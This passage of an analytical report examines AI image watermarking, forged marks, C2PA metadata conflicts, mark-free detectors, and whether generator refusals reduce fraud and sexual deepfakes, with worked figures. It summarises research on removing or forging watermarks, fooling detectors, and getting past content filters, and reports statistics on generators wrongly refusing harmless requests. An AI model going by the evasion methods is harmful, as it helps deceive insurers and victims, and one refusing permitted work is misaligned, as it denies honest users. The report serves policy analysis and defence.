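They also checked 750 processed images from five of the methods individually. The watermark was gone from 547 of them, and 520 were still close enough to the original picture. Only one escaped the trace detector, and it also met the other two conditions.

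These detectors could help the insurer in the earlier example, who received 900 photographs and 100 AI-made images. Suppose claimants had deliberately removed the marks from 10 of the fakes. A trace detector with these rates would catch about 10 fakes and wrongly flag about 9 photographs. A flag would therefore justify a closer look at a claim, but not rejecting it.

The results depend on the detector having seen examples of the same removal method, so it might miss a new one. Ordinary handling after removal can also weaken the traces. In one test with a very strict threshold, this handling cut the share of images caught from about 98% to 28%.

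People who remove watermarks can adapt to detectors that look for traces of the removal, and new detectors can be trained in response. When Goonatilake and Ateniese altered images specifically to fool one such detector, 99.97% got past it, but a newly trained detector then separated those images from clean ones almost perfectly. A new detector may not always succeed, because Goonatilake and Ateniese also proved that, under idealised assumptions, someone could remove a watermark without leaving any trace.

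Even a correct finding shows only that someone processed the image in a particular way. A designer who removed a mark because it caused trouble with a client's software would leave the same traces as a fraudster. The detectors also flagged 0.4% to 4.0% of clean images that the researchers had put through lighter, harmless versions of similar processing.

### Forged marks on real photographs

Suppose a newspaper publishes a real photograph of a politician accepting a bribe, and a supporter circulates a copy with a forged AI watermark. Anyone who checks that copy will find the mark, and the politician can cite the result as proof that the scene never happened. A forged watermark could be more damaging than a missing one, because people have good reason to trust a positive result.

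*Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such forgeries work against two research watermarks for open image generators. Without extra protection, the checkers accepted 98% to 100% of real photographs carrying a forged mark. An earlier defence still accepted up to 55%. It treated the forgeries it rejected as unmarked pictures, so the company whose mark had been copied never learned of the attack.

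In November 2026 Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that ties the mark to what the picture shows:

1. The generator makes a draft image, and a secret program reduces its content to a 128-bit summary.
2. The system hides that summary in the random starting values from which it generates the final image. The summary doesn't affect the picture's quality.
3. A checker later recovers the hidden summary and compares it with a new summary of the picture being checked.

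If the hidden summary describes a woman in a café and the picture shows a politician with an envelope of cash, the checker reports a forgery. It can also identify which of the company's images the forger copied the mark from. If heavy processing has made the summary unreadable, the checker normally returns "unverified" rather than reporting a forgery.

The defence accepted none of the forged marks on real photographs and reported 98% to 100% of them as forgeries, although each of these tests used only 100 pictures. It was less reliable when the forger put the mark on a newly generated picture. It accepted 1% to 2% of those forgeries in one set of tests and 10% to 13% in another, whose prompts were less like the captions used to train the summary program. It accepted at least 99% of unaltered genuine marked images, and at least 85% of those altered by compression, blurring and other changes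 that kept the content. It wrongly reported no more than about 1% of either group as forgeries.

Making the draft roughly doubles the generation time, which would be a serious problem for a company that produces billions of images a week. The defence also works only for watermarks that a generator adds while making the image, so Google couldn't simply attach it to SynthID. Gowal and colleagues instead train SynthID so that a mark copied from one picture shouldn't work on another. They also suggest keeping fingerprints of generated images for a limited time. A checker could then test a picture for both the right mark and a matching fingerprint, and a real photograph with a forged mark would fail the second test.

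### When the metadata and the watermark disagree

A valid C2PA signature shows who signed a record, but not whether the record is true. Nemecek and colleagues demonstrated this with AI images that carried both a watermark identifying them as AI-made and a valid record describing only human editing. The public Content Credentials website displayed one of these images as edited by a person, with no mention of AI. Its only warning was that the researchers' certificate was unrecognised, and a certificate from a trusted company would have avoided that warning.

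The website checked the metadata correctly, but it doesn't check for watermarks. A watermark reader would have returned the opposite result for the same file, so Nemecek and colleagues propose checking both together. The next table extends their scheme to show what a person can reasonably conclude from each combination of results.

| Signed record | Watermark found | No watermark found |
|---|---|---|
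| Discloses AI | Strong evidence that AI made or edited the picture | Probably AI-made or AI-edited; the watermark may be lost or never added |
| Valid, doesn't mention AI | The two conflict, so somebody should investigate | Depends on how far the reader trusts the signer |
| Missing or broken | An AI tool probably processed the picture, unless someone forged the mark | No conclusion |

The joint check correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including 2,000 with conflicting marks. The test was controlled and used one durable watermark, and the researchers did the signing themselves. If a watermark is lost, the check has nothing to compare with a misleading record, and the reader may trust the picture more than if it had no record.

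An honest user can end up with a file whose watermark and signed record conflict, so a conflict doesn't prove dishonesty. It would be better for signing software to check for an existing watermark before it issues a new record. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that the C2PA standard could require this. OpenAI's interface gives the two results separately and leaves the user to notice and interpret a conflict.

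### Detectors that don't need a mark

Detectors do poorly on images from recent generators, even when nobody tries to evade detection. This makes them a weak backup for watermarks, although removing a watermark doesn't remove the other features that a detector looks for.

In Tan and colleagues' study of legal evidence, the four general-purpose AI models detected, on average, 97.6% of the pictures from Alibaba's generator, but only 14.8% from OpenAI's and 5.9% from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. If all 100 of the insurer's fakes came from that Google generator, an average model would catch about six. Asking several models wouldn't help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Relying on their stated confidence wouldn't help either, because they were less accurate when it was higher.

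The models mistook none of the study's 200 real photographs for fakes, which is good for honest customers. But 200 photographs are too few to rule out a false positive rate of about 1.5%, which would mean wrongly suspecting roughly 13 of the insurer's 900 customers. The models avoided false positives by calling a picture fake only when the evidence was very strong. People made different mistakes from the models, so a model's positive result may add something to a claims handler's judgement, but a negative result adds very little.

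Detectors can do even worse on altered pictures. *WildFakeToolBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary image processing could defeat six detectors. The most effective single process succeeded on 25% to 100% of images, depending on the detector, but most processes had little effect.

In the second half of request B, the café owner wants a picture that passes an AI detector. Given these results, an ordinary picture from a good generator may pass anyway. If the provider declines to tune the image, an honest user loses little, but the advertising site also gains little protection. The site would do better to look for the watermark.

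### What an unmarked picture can show

An example with assumed figures shows why the same watermark can work well for a platform and badly for an insurer. A provider makes 10,000 marked images. Of these, 9,900 go to users who leave the mark alone, and ordinary handling destroys it in 1% of cases. The other 100 go to users who try to remove the mark, and 70% succeed.

| | Images | Mark still readable | Mark lost |
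|---|---|---|---|
| Users who ignore the mark | 9,900 | 9,801 | 99 |
| Users who try to remove it | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,831 | 169 |

A platform that reads the watermark can identify 98% of these images, which is enough to label most AI pictures in a feed, filter them out of search results, and catch careless hoaxers. But users who tried to remove the mark received only 1% of the images and account for 41% of those that lost it. If every fraudulent claimant tries to remove the mark, the insurer will find it in only 30% of their fakes.

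The 98% is therefore a poor guide to how well the watermark works against fraud. Providers and regulators that report how often marks survive should give separate figures for ordinary handling and deliberate removal. Failure under ordinary handling would be a serious fault, because nobody needs to attack a watermark that disappears in a screenshot. A more realistic aim for deliberate removal is to make it difficult and likely to leave traces. The EU's requirement that marks be as robust as is technically feasible allows for that distinction.

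Even if nobody could remove watermarks, an unmarked picture could still be AI-generated, because many generators don't add them. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey of AI image generators in which only 38% had adequate watermarking. An insurer or a court that treats an unmarked picture as genuine would favor those who worked hardest to hide its origin.

This weakens, but doesn't defeat, the case for making every realistic picture and marking it invisibly. The mark still identifies most images that people make for honest reasons or fake carelessly. In the flood claim, however, the provider can't promise that the insurer will be able to trace the picture, so the insurer needs other evidence.

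### Signing photographs in the camera

A camera can supply some of that evidence by signing photographs as it takes them. Nikon, Leica and Sony have added support for C2PA records to cameras. If the claimant's camera signed a picture of the flooded room and the signature is still valid, the insurer has positive evidence that the file came from that camera and hasn't changed since. Signatures would also help people when others call their real photographs fake. With a signed original, Senator McConnell's office could have answered some of the doubts about his photograph without relying on the newspaper in his hand.

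The signature is only as reliable as the key used to make it and the record it covers. A camera can validly sign a photograph of a staged scene, and a signed picture of a wet carpet doesn't show who owns the carpet or how it got wet. The insurer would still have to check the picture against the policy, the address and the weather.

Camera signatures are also as fragile as other C2PA metadata. A signature can survive if a photographer sends the original file to a newspaper, but it may be lost if a customer sends a photograph through a messaging app. A newspaper that crops a signed photograph has to sign a new record of the change, and its readers then have to trust the newspaper as well as the camera.

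Most genuine photographs have no signature, because people took them years ago or with devices that don't sign. An insurer could reasonably approve a claim faster when its photograph is signed, or ask for the original file when a claim is large. If it rejected unsigned photographs, it would turn away many honest customers, including those whose only camera is an old phone.

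## What refusal prevents, and how it interacts with marking

A signed photograph can support an honest claim, but it doesn't stop anyone from making a fake. Refusing a request can prevent a fake, but only if a hosted generator would otherwise have made it, the safeguards recognise what is wrong with the request, and the user doesn't then turn to another tool. Published tests show fairly well how safeguards handle sexual images, but little about how they handle fraud. No study appears to have tracked what users do after a refusal.

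### Harms on record

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its annual report on online crime for 2025. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). PPC Land reported about a million complaints of all kinds that year, with losses of $20.9 billion, so AI featured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI losses, and the FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The AI figures also include cloned voices, fake profiles and false identity documents, so they don't show how much money people lost to realistic pictures.

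Insurers describe a rise in AI-made claims. O'Hanlon (2026), in *Aviva stops 'record levels of claims fraud' as AI is abused*, reported that the British insurer Aviva stopped record levels of claims fraud in 2025, as fraudsters used more AI-generated images and documents. That record could partly reflect better detection. Cawley (2026), in *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'*, covered another report that attributes a rise in fake claims to AI. Australian insurers think their defences haven't kept pace with doctored photos and invented paperwork, according to Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026).

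Hughes (2026), in *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, wants technology providers as well as insurers to act. The title points to people with a real loss who forge evidence only because a chatbot makes it easy, and they may well stop if the chatbot declines.

Fabricated evidence has also reached shops and courts. Tan and colleagues cite reports that customers allegedly sent AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds, and that the platforms couldn't tell whether AI had altered the pictures. They also describe a California court that rejected an AI-generated video purporting to show a real witness and imposed sanctions for submitting it.

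The largest counts are of sexual images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok made 3 million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, including 23,000 of children, as The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of these (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The estimate may include images of invented people or of people who agreed to them, so it isn't a count of victims. But many of the images showed real people without their consent, which caused the international backlash that Chan (2026) describes in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash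 for generating sexualized images*.

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual fakes. In 41 days from late January 2026, they found 15,902 images and 8,203 videos. About 56% showed people who weren't celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier studies. The researchers think this is partly because users request pictures of people they know.

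### Which of these a provider could have refused

| Harm | Did a hosted generator make it? | Could its safeguards have recognised the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Senator McConnell on life support | Yes, OpenAI's | Yes, if they recognised him, though it could have been satire |
| Captured American soldiers | Yes, for the pictures with Gemini's logo | Perhaps, from the subject and the news |
| Grok's sexualised images | Yes | Yes, the harm is often visible in the picture |
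| Sexual fakes on 4chan | Mostly not | Open-weight models run without the developer's safeguards |
| False insurance and refund claims | Usually unknown | Rarely, unless the user mentions the claim |
| AI-related scams reported to the FBI | Unknown | Depends on the scam |

Grok is the clearest case of a provider that could have refused such requests but didn't. The Star reported that non-paying users could still use Grok to undress people in photographs after X claimed to have limited image editing to paying users. The separate Grok app kept producing such images after the technical block of 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

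Hosted services played a much smaller part in the 4chan images. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each fully generated image. It attributed 42.4% to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux, and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, another open-weight model. These attributions are guesses, and they exclude photographs in which only the clothing had been changed. The researchers saw only a few cases in which someone had bypassed the restrictions of a general-purpose hosted service.

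The developer of an open-weight model can't refuse individual requests, but it decides what to release. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes how Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion model in August 2022 with usage terms it couldn't enforce and a filter for sexual content that anyone running the model could switch off. The model's training data also included a substantial amount of sexual material. Modified versions of the model then became effective tools for making sexual images of people without their consent.

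Investigators of false claims usually don't know which generator made the picture, but hosted generators readily make pictures of this kind. All six generators in Tan and colleagues' experiment produced every picture of evidence the researchers asked for. A picture of a dented car or a spoiled meal breaks no rule on violence or nudity, so the safeguards were unlikely to block it.

### OpenAI's filter tests

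The earlier figures on OpenAI's filters came from the ordinary mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0. The next table compares them with the results in thinking mode.

| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures made | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the filters | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Of those, missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

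OpenAI's filters caught a smaller share of forbidden pictures in thinking mode than in ordinary mode. OpenAI reported that the prompt filter alone caught 47.8% in thinking mode and 77.2% in ordinary mode. Users would still have seen forbidden pictures about equally often in both modes. Thinking mode makes many harmful requests safe, so the filters had fewer forbidden pictures to catch, and those were probably harder to recognise. A provider that judged the modes only by the share its filters caught would therefore underrate thinking mode.

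OpenAI reported that the two versions of Images 2.5 let a forbidden picture reach the user on 1.09% and 1.41% of test prompts. Images 2.0 scored 1.64% on the same test, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. That 1.64% is nearly twice the rate Images 2.0 had in its own earlier test, so results from the two tests aren't comparable. None of these percentages apply to ordinary use, in which far fewer people ask for forbidden pictures.

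The results varied widely by subject. This table gives some of them for the version that scored 1.09%.

| Category | Safe picture made | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Other, including fabricated depictions of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

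Assuming every blocked prompt would have led to a forbidden picture, the safeguards missed fewer than 1% of the forbidden pictures in the sexual category but about 22% of those showing wrongdoing. This fits the idea that filters work best when the harm is visible.

The results don't show how often the generator would help someone who asks for a picture that passes a detector, because neither concealment nor fraud has its own category. They can't show how it handles the flood claim either, because a generator could fulfill every fraudulent request for that picture and still get an excellent score.

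### Honest requests that generators refuse

OpenAI measured wrongful refusals when it launched an earlier generator in March 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compared two arrangements. In one, only the prompt and output filters could stop a picture. In the other, the chat model could also refuse before passing the request on.

| Test | Forbidden output, filters only | Forbidden output, chat refusals added | Permitted requests refused, filters only | Permitted requests refused, chat refusals added |
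|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts by human testers to break the rules | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated attempts | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Prompts resembling real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

With the testers' prompts, adding chat refusals more than doubled wrongful refusals. With the realistic prompts, it reduced forbidden output by 0.3 percentage points and increased wrongful refusals by the same amount. But permitted requests are far more common than harmful ones. If 1% of requests were harmful, and the two rates applied to harmful and permitted requests respectively, chat refusals would prevent 3 forbidden pictures per 100,000 requests and wrongly refuse another 297 permitted requests. That might be justified if the three pictures were sexual fakes of real people, but not if they were slightly too gory.

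In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave five older systems harmless requests that looked suspicious, such as a scene from a video game about smuggling. The systems refused between 2.0% and 51.7% of them. Systems that handled harmful requests more safely generally refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 means the two always rise together.

Some filters still separated harmful requests from harmless ones better than others. DALL·E 3's developer interface refused 18.5% of the harmless requests and 57.2% of the harmful ones. FLUX1.1-Pro refused nearly twice as many of the harmless requests (35.9%) and slightly fewer of the harmful ones (54.6%). In the category of illegal activities, two systems refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones, which suggests they were reacting to alarming words.

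The evidence on newer generators is patchier. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, including 44.0% of those about race. The figure for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 was only 0.3% of requests. Google's model didn't fulfil a neutral request about a bartender who had just taken an order. Some of its failures may have been misunderstandings, because some prompts read more like essay topics than descriptions of pictures, and the model sometimes answered with text in the chat interface.

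Refusals can also affect some users more than others. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that DALL·E 3 refused 72% of political prompts in simplified Chinese about China, but under 17% of those for English-speaking countries. The rates were lower for OpenAI's newer GPT-Image.

A rule that protects people's likenesses can block an attempt to remove one. For *VisualErase* (2026), researchers asked a hosted GPT-based service to make the singer Taylor Swift unrecognisable in a photograph. The output filter blocked the first attempt. When they reworded the request, the prompt filter blocked it under the category for public figures. The test used only one photograph, but documentary makers who need to disguise a witness could have a similar problem.

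None of these tests measures how often providers refuse honest requests for realistic pictures of invented people or for help passing a detector. The earlier example about the word "undetectable" therefore still relies on an assumption that 198 of the 238 users refused were honest.

### When refusal and marking work against each other

A deceiver who gets a marked picture may be caught later because of the mark. If the provider refuses, the deceiver may give up or use an open-weight model that adds no mark. Refusal can therefore increase successful deception, as an example with assumed figures shows.

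Suppose 1,000 deceivers use a generator that marks its pictures, and the marks expose 30% of them, so 700 succeed. The provider then refuses 400 of the 1,000. The other 600 still get marked pictures, and 420 of them succeed. Those refused either give up or switch to a generator that doesn't mark its pictures, and everyone who switches succeeds.

| Share of the 400 who give up | Number who move and succeed | Total who succeed |
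|---|---|---|
| 10% | 360 | 780 |
| 30% | 280 | 700 |
| 50% | 200 | 620 |
| 90% | 40 | 460 |

If half of the refused deceivers give up, refusal prevents 80 successful deceptions. If only a tenth do, it adds 80.

Before the refusals, each of the 400 had a 70% chance of success. That chance falls to zero for those who give up and rises to 100% for those who move. If *R* is the number of deceivers refused, *m* the share of them whom marks would have exposed, and *g* the share who give up, the number of successful deceptions changes by *R*(*m* − *g*). Refusal therefore reduces deception only when *g* is greater than *m*. Refusing more people makes the effect larger but doesn't change its direction.

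Driving deceivers to other generators therefore does more harm when a provider's marks are reliable. If its marks exposed 80% of deceivers, refusal would help only if more than 80% of those refused gave up. With marks that exposed almost nobody, refusal would help even if nearly all of them switched to another generator.

The relevant *m* is that of the people the provider would refuse, which may differ from the average. Those who ask for concealment are probably more likely than other deceivers to try to remove a mark themselves. If marks would have exposed only 10% of them, refusing them helps if more than 10% give up. Careless fraudsters, by contrast, may give up easily, but marks would have exposed many of them.

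### What the calculation leaves out

A refused user may reword the request and get the picture from the same generator, or go to another hosted service whose marks are just as easy to check. In both cases the picture is still marked, so the refusal has changed nothing. A refusal makes a difference only when the user gives up or moves to a generator that doesn't mark its pictures.

Some of those who move will fail, because they can't get the software to work or because the picture isn't convincing. If a tenth of the 400 gave up and a quarter of the 360 who moved failed, 270 would succeed. The total would be 690, slightly below the 700 without refusals. But someone who has learned to use an open-weight model may keep using it, so a single refusal could leave their later pictures unmarked too.

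The calculation also treats exposure as undoing the harm. That is reasonable if an insurer finds the mark before paying, but much less so for a political hoax, because thousands of people may believe the picture before anyone checks it. If exposure undoes a share *v* of the harm, refusal reduces harm when *g* is greater than *m* × *v*. The values of *v* are assumed, and *m* is still 30%.

| Harm | Share undone by exposure (*v*) | Refusal helps if more than this share give up |
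|---|---|---|
| False claim caught before payment | 100% | 30% |
| Hoax exposed after many people have seen it | 20% | 6% |
| Sexual picture of a real person | 0% | 0% |

The zero in the last row is a simplification, since a mark might help a victim show that the picture is fake or help the police trace its maker. But the picture can humiliate her even when everyone knows that AI made it. In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, ordered Meta to remove an Instagram video that reportedly impersonated a private woman. Meta hadn't labelled the video as AI-made, partly because it wasn't detecting provenance metadata in videos at scale when the user posted it. A label would have informed viewers but left the woman's likeness on display. The Board considers sexualised AI impersonation non-consensual by default, and called on AI developers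 to build safeguards into their systems as well as attach Content Credentials.

The largest omission is the effect on honest users. If the provider refuses about five of them for each deceiver, as in the example about the word "undetectable", refusing 400 deceivers means refusing about 2,000 honest users. If half the deceivers give up, the provider refuses 25 honest users for each deception it prevents. If only a tenth give up, it still refuses 2,000 honest users, and successful deception increases. Some honest users would also move to unmarked models, which would make it harder for platforms to identify harmless AI pictures.

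### Whether refused users go elsewhere

No published study appears to measure the share of refused users who give up. A provider can see whether someone rewords a request or stops using the account, but not whether they open another program. The available evidence is about models and communities, and it is mixed.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) identified 23,947 open image models that people advertise for purposes banned by the main model-sharing sites. On 23 April 2025, Civitai, the site with the most of these models, tightened its rules. The next day, many copies appeared on an archive that publishes no content rules. That day accounted for 79% of the harmful models added to the archive that month. About 12% of the harmful models in the study stayed available after their original sites banned them.

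The migration that Wang and colleagues describe was of files. People who run or contribute to an archive can copy thousands of models without a single user changing sites. Civitai gained nearly as many new harmful models in May (446) as in April (451). The study therefore shows that refused users will have other sites to use, but not how many users switch to them.

About three quarters of the models were for sexual content, while only 58 were for spam and deception and 20 for political misinformation. But a fraudster doesn't need a specialised model, since an ordinary open-weight one can generate a fake photo of a flooded living room.

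Figures for sexual images suggest, roughly, that many people give up when a hosted service stops helping them. Grok made an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day over the 11 days the estimate covers, while users of the 4chan board posted about 590 sexual fakes a day. The comparison is crude, because the 4chan study covered one board and counted material that was more explicit, and many people make such images without posting them. Even so, most of Grok's users probably would not have gone to the trouble of installing an open-weight model.

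People whom hosted services refuse can still get fakes without learning the software, because a few skilled people can supply many others. On the 4chan board, most people who ask for fakes lack the skill to make them, so they upload a photograph and somebody else does the work. Cui and colleagues found that a small group of producers sustains the board, and that the most prolific made 780 items.

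Using open-weight models has also become easier. *Video Deepfake Abuse* describes how volunteers quickly built simple interfaces and ready-made workflows around Stable Diffusion for people without technical knowledge. As that continues, the share of people who give up after a refusal will probably fall.

How much refusal prevents may also depend on the harm. A customer who falsely claims a few pounds back for a mouldy loaf may give up after a refusal, because so little money is at stake. An organised group that files hundreds of false claims can set up an open-weight model once and use it for all of them. A provider's refusals may therefore stop many small frauds while barely affecting the largest operations.

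### Refusing the picture or only the concealment

If a generator makes the picture but declines to hide that it is AI-generated, a deceiver has less reason to switch to another generator than if it had refused outright, because they still get a picture, with its marks left in.

Suppose the 400 deceivers in the example are the ones who ask for concealment. If the provider makes their pictures and removes the marks, all 400 succeed. If it makes the pictures but refuses to remove the marks, assume that 100 leave, 300 accept the marked pictures, and the marks expose 30% of those 300. The totals again include the 420 successful deceivers who didn't ask for concealment.

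| Provider's response | Successes if half of those who leave give up | Successes if a tenth of those who leave give up |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the picture and hides its origin | 820 | 820 |
| Refuses the picture | 620 | 780 |
| Makes the picture, declines to hide its origin | 680 | 720 |

Both kinds of refusal are better than helping with the concealment. Refusing the picture prevents more deception than declining only the concealment if many people give up, but less if few do. Nobody knows how many give up, so on these figures the partial refusal is safer, because its results vary less. It also inconveniences honest users less, because many of them only want a realistic picture.

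The figures are too favorable to the partial refusal because they assume that marks expose 30% of the deceivers who accept a marked picture, although these people have already shown that they want the mark gone. If many of them removed it themselves, so that marks exposed only 10%, the totals for the partial refusal would rise to 740 and 780. Refusing the picture would then be much better if half gave up, and equally good if only a tenth did.

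The calculation therefore supports refusing to make the picture when a user has said they plan to cheat an insurer, because that user has a motive to remove any mark and a refusal would turn away few honest people. When the user has only asked for a picture that passes a detector, it is safer to make the picture but decline to help hide that it was generated.

OpenAI hasn't reported how often users accept the safe versions that its thinking mode makes and how often they leave instead. For a sexual picture of a real person who hasn't consented, refusing only to hide that the picture is generated would be useless, because the picture itself is the harm.
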